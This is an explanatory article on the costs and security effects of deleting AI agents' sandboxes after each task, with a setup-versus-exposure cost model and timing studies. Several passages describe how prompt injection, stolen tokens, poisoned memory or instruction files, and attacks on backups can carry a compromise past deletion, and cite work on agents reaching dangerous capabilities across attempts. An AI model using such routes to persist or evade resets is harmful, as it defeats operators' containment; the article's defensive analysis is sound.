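# Deleting AI agents' environments after each task: usefulness costs, safety gains and the shift to persistent agents

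## What teardown by default deletes and what it leaves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It receives a request, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. An agent that writes software or analyses data needs a computer to work on, and companies that host such agents commonly supply a temporary one. This may be a container (a walled-off set of processes and files that shares its host's operating-system kernel) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel). Both are called *execution environments*, though vendors mostly say "sandbox".

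*Teardown by default* means that the operator deletes the execution environment when the task or session ends, unless someone chooses to keep it. A *session* is one continuous record of messages and tool calls between the agent and a user or an automatic trigger. A *persistent environment* is one that the operator keeps after a task and reuses for later ones, even if it is suspended in between. Deletion limits what a mistake or an attack can leave behind, but it also discards work that the next task may have to repeat. The size of both effects depends on what was stored in the environment, and much of what an agent accumulates is stored elsewhere.

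### One coding task from start to deletion

Suppose a developer asks Vibe Code Web, a coding agent hosted by the French company Mistral, to fix a date-handling bug in a program. The program's code is in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The agent's machine starts from an image, a stored template of a file system. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, the image contains Linux, a command shell, the version-control program Git, common programming languages and some utilities. Mistral updates the image periodically, so two tasks a month apart may start with slightly different tool versions even though both start clean.

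The *cold start* is the wait while the provider creates the new environment and gets it ready for commands. *Setup* comes next: cloning the repository (copying it onto the machine), installing the packages the program needs, and doing anything else required before the task begins. On Vibe Code Web, the agent itself installs anything the image lacks. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setup step, in which a script written by the developer runs with internet access and any passwords it needs. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex then removes those passwords before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access unless the developer turns it on.

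The end of setup is also a convenient time to take a *snapshot*, a saved copy of an environment's files, and sometimes its memory, from which another environment can start. A *pre-task snapshot* is taken after setup but before the agent acts, so it holds nothing the agent did. Anthropic takes one for its coding agent, Claude Code, and later sessions start from it and skip the setup script, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. A *post-task snapshot* is taken after the agent has acted, so it keeps the agent's work along with any compromise.

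Then the agent reads the date-handling code, edits it, and runs the tests. It may also ask the developer a question and wait. When it has a fix, it pushes a branch (a separate line of changes) to GitHub and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Mistral and Anthropic both leave the session open after the push so that the developer can comment and the agent can revise. For results other than code, OpenAI publishes the contents of one designated output folder in its hosted sandboxes at the end of each turn, and those copies remain downloadable after the sandbox is gone.

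Mistral deletes the machine when the session stops, reaches a time limit or fails, according to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*. The branch and the pull request stay on GitHub, and the developer can still read the session's history for as long as the retention policy allows. Everything else on the machine is deleted, so if the session fails before the agent has pushed anything, the unfinished fix is lost. The developer can't reopen the session, and a further request requires a new machine and a new clone. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, works in the same kind of machine, which GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* calls an "ephemeral development environment".

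### The layers of state

| Layer | What it holds | After the machine is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | Instructions, messages and tool results that the model reads at each step | Survives if the provider keeps the session log elsewhere |
| Files and packages | Cloned code, edits, installed software, build output | Gone, apart from exported copies |
| Running processes | Databases, test servers, open connections | Gone |
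| Agent memory | Notes, instruction files or database records that the agent reads in later sessions | Survives if it sits outside the machine |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and access tokens | The machine's copy is gone, but the credential still works |
| Changes in outside services | Pushed code, sent messages, edited records, new accounts | Survive |

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, resends the relevant text each time. Providers differ in where they keep that text. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company first ran its hosted agents with the log, harness and sandbox in a single container, and the session was lost when the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log and the harness out. If the container fails now, the agent gets a failed tool call and can request a new container and continue.

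This makes the service more reliable, but one log can also outlast several machines. That matters for *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in material such as a web page or a file and follows it as if its user had written it. Starting a fresh container does not remove such text from the log, which has to be cleared separately. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session on its platform erases both the session's events and its sandbox, whereas a session that has finished its work goes idle and remains. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes the service as "stateful by design", with conversation history, sandbox state and outputs all stored on the company's servers.

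Deletion handles files and packages best. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a package that the agent installs halfway through a task does not reach any other session. Running processes are more fragile, because they can end even when the files survive. Anthropic's snapshot keeps a database program that the setup script installed, but if the script also started the database, someone has to start it again in each session. Similarly, when an agent on the network company Cloudflare's platform sleeps between events, its database rows and schedules survive, but in-memory variables, timers and half-finished network requests do not, according to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*.

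*Agent memory* is harder to classify because it can look like an ordinary file. On Anthropic's platform, a memory store appears as a directory inside the sandbox, and the agent writes to it with its usual tools. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the platform copies those writes to a store outside the machine. A note saved in that directory is therefore available in the next session, unlike one saved elsewhere in the sandbox. The platform also records every change as a separate version, and these versions can remain after the note is deleted, generally for 30 days. A repository can serve as memory too. Codex and Claude Code read instruction files kept with the code (AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md), so if an agent edits one and the change reaches the main branch, every later clone includes the edit.

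Deleting a sandbox destroys its copy of a credential but does not revoke the credential. Mistral, for example, places a GitHub access token inside the sandbox, and an attacker who sends the token elsewhere before the sandbox is deleted can keep using it until it expires or someone revokes it. In Anthropic's earlier design, stolen tokens would have let an attacker open new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. Anthropic responded by keeping tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For keys that programs expect to find on the machine, the sandbox holds a placeholder, and the platform swaps in the real key as a request leaves. However, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* notes that if a program trades the stored key for a temporary token, the temporary token arrives in the sandbox in plain form. Deleting a session also does not withdraw a stored credential, which takes a separate step.

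Deletion does not undo changes the agent has made in outside services. An agent with open internet access can submit forms, post data, alter records and create accounts, and on some sites even a request that only fetches a page changes something, as Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns. Deletion also cannot recall files the agent has sent out. The pull request in the example remains too. Useful fixes and malicious changes both leave the machine through pull requests, and if a reviewer merges a malicious change, the next clean machine will clone it.

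An *exposed task* is one that starts in an environment already compromised by an earlier task. Teardown prevents earlier tasks from exposing later ones through the machine, provided the deletion works and every task starts from a clean image or a clean pre-task snapshot. Earlier tasks can still affect later ones through memory, the repository or a stolen credential. Deletion sometimes fails. *Persistent vs ephemeral AI sandboxes*, a guide from Northflank, a hosting company that sells both kinds, notes that abandoned environments may keep their credentials and network access longer than intended.

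### Long tasks, persistent environments and always-on agents

In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) separates three things that discussions of the subject tend to conflate: long chains of reasoning, processes that run for hours or days, and agents with an identity that outlives any one task. For the question of deletion, it helps to draw slightly different distinctions, between long tasks, persistent environments (those kept after a task ends) and *always-on agents*, which keep state across sessions and can start work from a schedule or an event without a new request. Any of these can occur without the other two.

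A task that lasts for days can go through several teardowns. Osmani describes a method called the "Ralph loop", in which a script picks the next unfinished item from a list, starts the agent with a fresh context, runs the tests, adds a line to a progress file and repeats. The agent remembers nothing between rounds and learns where it stands by reading the files. Suppose an agent working this way needs four days to move a large program to a new version of a library, and Mistral's limit of 24 hours per session applies. Each day a new machine clones the branch, and the agent reads the progress file, converts some more modules and pushes the result. Mistral then deletes the machine, which makes four deletions over the whole task. The agent has to push the list and the progress file along with the code; otherwise, the next day's session has to work out from the code alone what is done.

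A single machine can also serve one job for a long time and then be deleted. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes stay up between turns for as long as they receive keep-alive signals, and OpenAI may delete one after an hour without signals or activity.

Persistent environments, for their part, need not belong to an always-on agent. In Google's agent service a sandbox lasts seven days and each new interaction resets the clock, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. A developer who came back every few days could use the same machine indefinitely, and so could several agents that share its identifier. Keeping the files does not by itself cause anything to run in between. (Product documents add some confusion here. In Anthropic's, an "environment" is a saved configuration that lasts until the customer archives or deletes it, and each session that uses it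 gets a new container.)

An always-on agent can work even if its environment is deleted after each task. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) stresses that such an agent is asleep most of the time. When an event arrives, the agent wakes, does some work, saves what it needs and goes back to sleep. Only the saved state and the list of things that can wake the agent have to last. Cloudflare similarly describes its agents as durable identities rather than running processes. Anthropic also lets customers start agents on a schedule (*New in Claude Managed Agents*), and each new session gets a fresh container. An agent that checks a discussion channel every morning could therefore run on a different machine every day, with its notes in a memory store. Whether an always-on agent works as well this way as in a persistent environment probably depends a lot on how much of its useful state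 is in files and processes.

### Reasons to delete and reasons to keep

People delete environments mainly to get a known starting point. When every task begins from the same image, a package installed during one task cannot change the outcome of the next, and failures are easier to reproduce. Deletion also removes leftover access, such as a token on disk or a program that an attacker left running. It also keeps tasks separate, which matters most when they belong to different users or when one of them handles untrusted material. Tasks still need isolation while they run because, as Northflank points out, a weakly isolated container can be compromised even if it exists only briefly.

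The most common reason to keep an environment is to avoid repeating setup. A coding agent that returns to one repository many times can reuse the clone, the packages and the build output. People also want to keep what the agent has learned. Osmani, borrowing from Anthropic, compares losing that knowledge to staffing a software project in shifts where each engineer arrives with no memory of the last shift. Some of the knowledge fits into notes stored outside the machine, but some is in the state of the workspace, such as which files are half converted or which experiment produced which output. Some work also needs processes that continue, such as a test server or a long computation, so the operator has to keep the machine running or save its memory as well as its files.

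A single job can use both persistent and disposable environments. For long projects, Northflank recommends one persistent workspace for the repository and its packages, and disposable environments for tests, untrusted tools and trial changes. Only the required result or a reviewed file comes back from a disposable environment before the operator destroys it.

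## A simple model of setup cost and exposure

A simple calculation can express both repeated setup and the harm from exposed tasks as amounts of time. One input is unknown, so the calculation can't determine which policy is better, but it shows which facts about an agent's work matter most.

### Task length and the setup share

Let s be the time a task loses to cold start and setup together, and let w be the time the agent then spends working. The setup share of the task is

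s / (s + w)

The share falls as tasks lengthen, because s doesn't depend on how long the agent works. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a median s of 201 seconds over 1,750 benchmark runs. At that value, setup takes 40% of the total time for a task with five minutes of work, 18% for fifteen minutes, 8% for forty minutes and 1.4% for four hours. A developer who sends an agent many small requests therefore saves much more setup time by keeping the environment than one who hands over a day's work at once.

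Agents are becoming able to do longer tasks. The best-known measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

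These hours measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs, so they can't stand in for w. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were four times as fast, it would finish a 27-hour task in under seven hours, and setup would take 0.8% of the total. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent that works through a long queue of unrelated small fixes is still doing short tasks, and if its environment is deleted after each fix, it has to repeat the full setup every time.

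Much everyday work may also be shorter than the headline horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on its own research tasks of four to eight human hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, so most of those attempts still failed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam estimates how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed 80% of the time. His figures are about nine minutes of human work at Google and, after an adjustment of his own, 16 minutes at OpenAI. At the same fourfold speed, an agent would finish the 16-minute task in four minutes, and setup would take 46% of the total. These figures don't measure typical task length either, because people do give agents tasks that may fail. To apply the formula, an operator needs the spread of running times in their own workload.

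When tasks are longer, deleting the environment after each one requires less total setup time but gives less protection. If an operator divides 48 hours of work into quarter-hour tasks, the work needs 192 environments and nearly 11 hours of setup. With four-hour tasks, it needs 12 environments and 40 minutes of setup, but a compromise in the first minutes of a task can last for almost four hours before deletion ends it.

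### Counting exposed tasks

Suppose an operator runs L tasks one after another in the same environment. Each task independently has probability p of compromising the environment, which then stays compromised until the operator deletes it.

The first task can't be exposed, since no earlier task has used the environment. Task number k starts clean only if none of the k − 1 tasks before it caused a compromise, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Its chance of being exposed is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these chances from k = 1 to k = L gives L minus a geometric series, and summing the series gives the expected number of exposed tasks:

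E = L − [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(L−1)] = L − (1 − (1 − p)^L) / p

When pL is small, E is close to pL(L − 1)/2. A run of L tasks contains L(L − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later task, and in each pair the earlier task has a chance p of exposing the later one. Doubling the number of tasks in an environment therefore roughly quadruples the expected exposure but only doubles the setup time saved.

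### A break-even example

Let p be 0.1%, which is an invented number. We could not use measured attack rates directly as p, because they are usually the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and p also depends on how often attackers try.

E is 0 with one task per environment, about 0.19 with 20 and about 18.6 with 200. Reuse avoids every setup except the first, so it saves s(L − 1), or about 64 minutes over 20 tasks and 667 minutes over 200. Dividing the time saved by E, the number of exposed tasks, gives the break-even loss per exposed task. Deletion after every task is better than reuse if each exposed task results in a loss of more than about 5.6 hours at L = 20, or about 36 minutes at L = 200.

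Changing the invented number changes the answer almost in proportion:

| Chance of compromise per task | Exposed tasks in 20 | Break-even cost, 20 tasks | Exposed tasks in 200 | Break-even cost, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 56 hours | 2.0 | 5.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 5.6 hours | 18.6 | 36 minutes |
| 1% | 1.8 | 36 minutes | 113 | 6 minutes |

For small pL, the break-even cost is about 2s/(pL), so an operator who is unsure of p by a factor of a hundred is unsure of the break-even cost by nearly the same factor. As L grows without limit, the break-even cost falls towards s, because almost every task is exposed and reuse saves one setup per task.

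All these losses are measured in hours of setup delay, but an hour of delay doesn't always matter equally. If a developer waits for each new environment, losing 64 minutes over 20 tasks matters. If the agent works overnight, the delay may hardly matter, and then even a minor exposure justifies deletion.

An operator can also delete the environment after every L tasks, instead of after each task or only at the end of the run. If an exposed task costs c, the average cost per task is about s/L + cp(L − 1)/2, which is lowest when L is close to the square root of 2s/(cp). With p at 0.1% and c at 5.6 hours, the best L is four or five. The cost is then about 80 seconds per task, compared with about 200 for deleting after every task or after every 20. Deleting after every task has the lowest cost only if c exceeds s/p, which here is 56 hours.

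*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) gives some formal support for a fixed interval. It extends FlipIt, a game in which a defender and a hidden attacker compete for control of a resource, and names refreshing virtual machines as one application. It proves that resetting at regular intervals is a best response for the defender when the gaps between attacks are random draws from one distribution. A real operator often knows more than this defender, such as which tasks read pages from the open web, and could delete the environment right after a risky task.

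### Correlated attacks and attacks in several steps

The formula for E assumes that tasks are independent, but they often aren't. If every task reads the same repository, for example, a prompt injection there endangers all of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case in which a single hidden variable decides the outcome of every attempt. If the same were true here, an attack would succeed in all L tasks with probability p and otherwise in none. The average rate per task would still be p, but the expected number of exposed tasks would drop to p(L − 1), which is 0.02 instead of 0.19 for 20 tasks, and 0.2 instead of 18.6 for 200. Deletion would not protect even those tasks, because the same injection would compromise each new machine. For a given p, this kind of correlation therefore weakens the case for deletion.

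The case for deletion is stronger when an attack needs several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study an agent that must pass k milestones to complete a dangerous task. It has B attempts in total, and each has probability p of passing a milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is about Bp^k when that number is small. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!. For two milestones, 200 attempts and p at 0.1%, the chance is 0.02% with resets and just under 2% without them. They model the agent's own dangerous capability, but the same arithmetic applies to an intruder who needs first a foothold and then a password, provided that each failed attempt ends in deletion and leaves nothing behind. The formula for E leaves out this benefit because it treats a compromise as a single step.

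### Harm that deletion does not prevent

Deletion can't undo harm done in the task where the compromise happens. The expected number of tasks in which an attack succeeds is pL under either policy (0.02 over 20 tasks and 0.2 over 200). Because this number cancels out of the comparison, c must be the *extra* cost of exposing a later task. An attacker who steals the one database password they want in the first minute may gain almost nothing from the next 19 tasks. But if each later task brings a different customer's files onto the machine, every exposure may do as much harm as the original compromise. Reuse can therefore be better for a developer working on one project, and deletion better for a service that handles many customers' data, even when p and L are the same.

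The model has also assumed that deletion is complete and that no other channel carries a compromise forward. Suppose a fraction f of compromises survives deletion, through agent memory, a repository or a stolen credential, and affects every later task. The expected number of exposed tasks under deletion is then E with fp in place of p, rather than zero, and deletion prevents only the difference between this and the original E. If half of all compromises survive, the break-even cost in the example rises from 5.6 to about 11 hours at L = 20, and from 36 to 74 minutes at L = 200. If 90% survive, it rises to about 56 hours and 6.3 hours. The multiplier is roughly 1/(1 − f), so a small f changes the result little, but an operator who deletes machines while leaving most other channels open incurs the full setup cost and gets only a small part of the protection.

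Part of f depends on where the operator keeps the clean copy. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of storing backups. Both could repair ordinary corruption, but only backups stored outside the agent's reach survived an attack that also tried to destroy them. Recovery from those backups worked in all eight attacks tested. Teardown therefore requires that the agent cannot write to the image or pre-task snapshot from which the next task starts.

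Resetting one layer of state but not another can also cause new errors, even when no attacker interferes with the recovery. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the result and records a pass. If a recovery system then restores the old files but keeps the agent's record, the agent may release the infected repository as verified. The same mismatch could occur in a service that replaces a failed machine but keeps the session log, unless the agent checks the files again.

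### Adding the cost of relearning

So far a fresh environment has cost only s, as though nothing in the old one had any value. Let r be the time an agent spends in each new environment recovering what it knew in the last, such as which tests fail for unrelated reasons or how the build works. Then s + r replaces s throughout, and the break-even cost becomes roughly

2(s + r) / ((1 − f)pL)

Ten minutes of relearning per task would roughly quadruple the break-even cost in the original example, to about 22 hours at L = 20 and 2.4 hours at L = 200. If half of compromises also survive, the figure at L = 20 rises to 45 hours. Setup time is fixed, but a long task may build up more knowledge worth keeping, so relearning time r could grow with w. The overhead share might then fall more slowly than s/(s + w) as tasks get longer.

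Time horizons don't help estimate r, which has to capture the value of an agent's history. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and it compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who lack the familiarity with a code base that most real work draws on. Deletion puts an agent in a similar position at the start of every task. A 27-hour horizon measures what an agent can do without a history.

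Relearning probably takes much more work for some workloads than for others. In the recovery tests on self-hosted agents, the median session changed one of the agent's own state files or records, but the average per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 depending on the kind of use. Restoring an older copy discards those changes along with the attacker's.

The value of r can also be negative, because an agent's accumulated state can be bad. In one experiment, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, reset the code environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern may be chance, since runs picked for poor results tend to look better on a second try. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent left to run for tens of hours became less active and fell into idle loops, and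 restarting its session every hour helped. But the agent kept its workspace through the restarts and was told five minutes before each one to update its memory files. The benefit therefore came from clearing the conversation while keeping the files, which would also keep any compromise stored in them.

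## Timing studies of start-up, setup and restore

The model above uses a single number, 201 seconds, for the time before an agent can start work. In practice the wait has several parts, and an operator who deletes environments can shorten some of them a great deal. The cold start lasts until the new machine can run a command, and setup follows. *Resuming* is a separate operation, in which the provider wakes a suspended environment that has already been set up. Published start-up times range from 27 milliseconds to 13 minutes, mostly because people start and stop timing at different points.

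### From an empty machine to a prepared one

Creating a container is quick. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) timed 50 starts per configuration with Docker, a widely used program for running containers. On a cloud machine with a solid-state disk that already held the image, a container started in about 0.55 seconds, and a 155 MB image took no longer than a 5 MB one. The smallest image took twice as long to start from a hard disk and nearly three times as long with Docker on a Mac, but every average was under two seconds.

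The wait is longer when the machine doesn't already have the image. In *Readie* (2026), Sivaraman, Li and colleagues fetched an image with three common Python packages over a fast connection. The sandbox took 17.4 seconds to be ready to run code, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Even with packages already on disk, Python took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds to load one for the first time and spent more than half of that time compiling.

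The 201 seconds come from AOS-Bench, a benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues ran five pairings of model and harness on command-line tasks. They report environment setup as one phase, without separating the time spent fetching images. Setup took more than 366 seconds in one run in ten, and 1,076 seconds in the slowest. Installing the agent's own software added a median of 13 seconds, or 71 for Codex, whose harness also installs the Node.js runtime. On one image that installation failed in all 29 attempts, so rebuilding an environment may fail as well as take time.

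The median time the agents then spent working was 2,403 seconds, or 40 minutes. Based on the two medians, setup took about 8% of the total time. However, the 1,750 runs had between 1 and 30 tasks each, so 8% isn't the share for a typical task. On the medium workloads, a single task took roughly 15 minutes with the fastest system (GPT-5.6-sol in Codex) and 41 minutes with the slowest (GLM-5.3 in Claude Code). Setup would then be about 18% of the total for the fastest system and 8% for the slowest. Setup therefore takes up a larger share of the time with faster models, unless people give them longer tasks.

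Some projects need much longer. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an Elixir application whose setup installs two programming languages, downloads the packages and builds an index for a code-checking tool. The index alone can take 5 to 10 minutes, and the full setup often takes 13 minutes or longer. The user reports waiting 15 minutes for changes of a few lines, even with Codex's caching. This is one undated complaint about an unusually heavy project, so it is weak evidence about the average. But deletion is most wasteful in cases like this, where a slow build precedes a tiny task and setup takes well over 80% of the time.

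### One container per task or one for a whole stream

AOS-Bench also compares separate containers with a shared one. In its *individual* setting, each task runs alone in its own container. In its *stream* setting, ten or twenty tasks arrive over time in one container with four processors and 8 GiB of memory. The agent decides when to take on more work and how to organise it, but it can't choose which task comes next. Zhu and colleagues divide the successful work per minute in the stream by the same figure for the individual runs.

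The shared container came out ahead for all five systems on the ten-task workloads, by factors of 1.5 to 2.2. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, for example, finished in 102 minutes instead of 213, and its success rate fell by only about two points. It would be easy to read this as the benefit of keeping an environment. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the ratios as measures of efficiency, for several reasons:

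- They add up the individual times as though the tasks had run one after another, while an agent in the shared container can work on several tasks at once.
- Each individual run has the processors and memory to itself, so these runs receive more resources in total.
- The agent in the stream gets extra instructions about working quickly, which the individual runs lack.
- Individual runs need one setup per task, and the stream needs one for the whole workload.

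The last point is slightly odd because the formula for the ratio counts only execution time, so the saving in setup time should mostly come on top of the published ratios. For ten tasks, that saving is nine setups, or about 30 minutes. This is much less than the 111 minutes that Claude Opus 5 saved in execution, most of which probably came from overlapping the tasks. An operator could get the same overlap by running ten disposable containers side by side, but would need more hardware.

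Sharing a container also lowered every system's success rate by 13 to 23 points on the twenty-task workloads, mainly because agents never started some tasks, ran out of time or used too much memory. Running tasks one after another in a persistent environment would largely avoid this competition between tasks, but not leftover files, which also affected the results. Five of the workloads contained two tasks that had to write their answers to the same file. In 75 runs, the two tasks never both passed, although each passed in isolation. Leftover files may sometimes help. One programming task scored zero for all five systems when it ran alone, but between 13% and 40% in the shared container. Zhu and colleagues suggest that files from other tasks may explain this, but have not established it.

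### Advertised and measured speeds

Companies that sell sandboxes advertise far shorter times than any of these. Wondrasek (2026), in *E2B, Daytona, Modal, and Sprites.dev*, gives cold starts of 27 to 150 milliseconds for those four platforms. Novita AI, a competitor, puts Daytona's cold start at under 90 milliseconds, citing Daytona's documentation. These figures measure the time to start a bare machine, usually from the provider's own snapshot.

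LogRocket, a software company with a blog for developers, tested five platforms in 2026. Its test program measured the time from creating a sandbox until a command had run inside it. The program then suspended the sandbox and timed its return in the same way.

| Platform | Create, to first command | Return, to first command | How the sandbox returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.72 s | 0.66 s | Pauses and resumes in place |
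| Daytona | 0.74 s | 1.25 s | Stops, then starts again |
| Vercel | 1.85 s | 3.33 s | Resumes a persistent sandbox |
| Modal | 2.44 s | 2.35 s | Starts a new sandbox from a snapshot |
| Blaxel | 2.82 s | 1.92 s | Wakes from standby |

Daytona took about eight times as long as the figure Novita AI quotes. LogRocket attributes this to vendors often timing a warm system from nearby, whereas distance and the round trip add to a customer's wait. Both kinds of number can therefore be accurate. Blaxel's *Sub-second sandbox startup* separates creating a sandbox from resuming one, which many comparisons do not. In LogRocket's test, however, Blaxel took longer than a second to do either.

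On Vercel and Daytona, restoring a kept sandbox took longer than creating a new one, by about 1.5 seconds on Vercel. Keeping an environment on these platforms therefore saves time only by skipping setup. The extra 1.5 seconds is trivial for a task that needs three minutes of setup, but a short calculation that needs only the standard image starts sooner in a fresh sandbox, which is also cleaner.

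Keeping an environment also costs money while nobody uses it. LogRocket estimates that 50 agents, each with one sandbox used for two hours a day, would cost about $533 a month on E2B, Daytona or Blaxel. The same use would cost roughly $3,800 on Vercel, which charges for memory around the clock if the sandbox has to be available immediately. The estimate for Modal is lowest, at $426, but it omits the cost of rebuilding the agent's state every time the agent wakes.

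### Training runs and everyday work

Much of the timing evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Each attempt, called a *rollout*, usually gets a fresh environment so that one attempt can't distort another's score.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) divides the infrastructure time of a rollout into creating the environment, preparing it, running each action and coordinating the work. Its tests ran fixed sequences of commands on a single container, a commercial hosted sandbox, a container under Kubernetes (software that schedules containers across many machines) and a cloud virtual machine. Each test ran 100 times. For a trivial command, the slowest cold start took up to 110 times as long as the fastest. On the most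 realistic workload, which cloned a repository, applied a patch and ran tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox, because the work took up most of the time on both.

In the same study, sequences of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest infrastructure and 42.5 on the slowest. A developer waiting for a single task would hardly notice the 19-second difference, but over a million such rollouts it adds up to 5,316 machine-hours. Much of a long sequence's time is unrelated to deletion, because a persistent environment on the same infrastructure would have the same delay per action. The study calculates that an extra second of start-up adds 278 machine-hours to a million rollouts, while an extra tenth of a second per action adds 4,167.

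All five authors work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and the hosted sandbox had the fastest cold start. The comparison between products therefore deserves some caution, but the breakdown into steps is still useful. The study also leaves out the time a model takes to choose each action, so a real task with 150 actions would last much longer than 42.5 seconds, and start-up would be a smaller part of it.

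In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed complete rollouts, including the model's work. Preparing a container took about 90 seconds out of roughly 350, or a quarter. They then gave each task a private directory instead of a container, which still hid other tasks' files, and unpacked ready-made Python packages into it. This cut preparation to about 23 seconds, or 8 to 9% of a shorter rollout. Models trained either way scored similarly on a standard bug-fixing test. A quarter is probably too high an estimate for everyday work, since they stopped each agent after 300 seconds and the tasks in AOS-Bench took several times as long.

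Training differs from everyday work in other ways that make deletion easier. The operator knows every task in advance and can prepare its environment, and nobody needs the files once an attempt is scored. A deployed agent may have to open a private repository that the provider has never seen, and its user may come back the next day with a follow-up request. Training studies are therefore good evidence of how fast a provider can produce clean, prepared machines, but weak evidence of what a user loses when a machine is deleted.

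### How file and memory snapshots work

An operator can use a snapshot to avoid repeating setup without having to keep the machine from an earlier task, but what the snapshot preserves depends on how the system creates it.

File snapshots often rely on a file system built as a stack of read-only layers with one writable layer on top, which programs can use like an ordinary file system. When a program changes an existing file, the system copies the file into the top layer and changes the copy. To take a snapshot, the system freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore the snapshot, it drops the later layers and adds a new empty one above the frozen stack. Neither operation has to copy the whole disk. However, a file snapshot does not save anything that exists only in memory, such as a dataset loaded in an open Python session.

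Memory snapshots save running programs. The system pauses the programs so that nothing changes during the copy, then writes out their memory and details such as which files each program has open and which instruction comes next. To restore a program, the system rebuilds it from these records and lets it continue. Some systems shorten the wait by loading each part of the memory only when the program needs it. A Linux tool called CRIU saves and restores individual programs, and virtual-machine software can do the same for a whole machine, including its operating system.

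A memory snapshot alone doesn't preserve the disk. If files have changed since the snapshot, the restored program continues with data that no longer matches them. The reverse mismatch is also common. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that some coding agents undo their work by resetting the repository with Git, which restores the files but leaves the newer contents in the memory of any program still running.

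The remedy is to save the files and memory at the same moment. E2B briefly pauses a sandbox and captures both together, according to *Safe to Resume?*, and *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that pairs a CRIU copy of the running programs with a snapshot of the file system. This restores only the machine, so network connections are still a problem because the server at the other end isn't restored too. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat a package download after a restore, whereas undoing a write to a remote database requires support on the database's side.

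### Going back and rebuilding between actions

DeltaBox is a sandbox that Dong and colleagues built for agents that search. Such an agent tries an action, checks the result, and often returns to an earlier point to try something else. On a set of bug-fixing tasks, each search needed about 26 saves and 28 restores. Most existing methods are too slow for this or preserve only half of the state:

| Method | Files | Running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
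|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the directory | Kept | Lost | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Save a Docker container as an image | Kept | Lost | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | Need a separate snapshot | Kept | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | Kept | Kept | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Kept | Kept | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changed about 12% of the sandbox's memory and 0.005% of its files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. It freezes the file layer and makes a suspended duplicate of the agent's running program. This takes 10.83 milliseconds on average and happens while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. To restore an earlier state, DeltaBox switches the file layers and starts a copy of the suspended duplicate, which takes 1.86 milliseconds. If it has discarded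 the duplicate to free memory, it restores the program from disk in about 9 milliseconds. Saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of total time with DeltaBox and 39 to 51% with the sandboxes it was compared with.

These speeds are for rolling back state inside a virtual machine that is already running, which is weaker than deleting the machine. DeltaBox does not restore the virtual machine's kernel, files outside the task's repository, or the program that handles network traffic. An attacker's changes to any of these would survive a rollback. Fast rollback is better suited to undoing ordinary side effects. DeltaBox, for instance, saves the state before a test run and restores it afterwards to remove the temporary files the tests leave behind.

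Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, go further and delete the sandbox between one action and the next. Their aim is to save memory. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and its sandbox holds on to memory throughout. If many agents share a computer, those idle sandboxes can use up what the active ones need. TenonAgent may delete a sandbox only if it meets four conditions:

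- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the record of progress.
- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action depends on a background service, an open connection or a live shell session.
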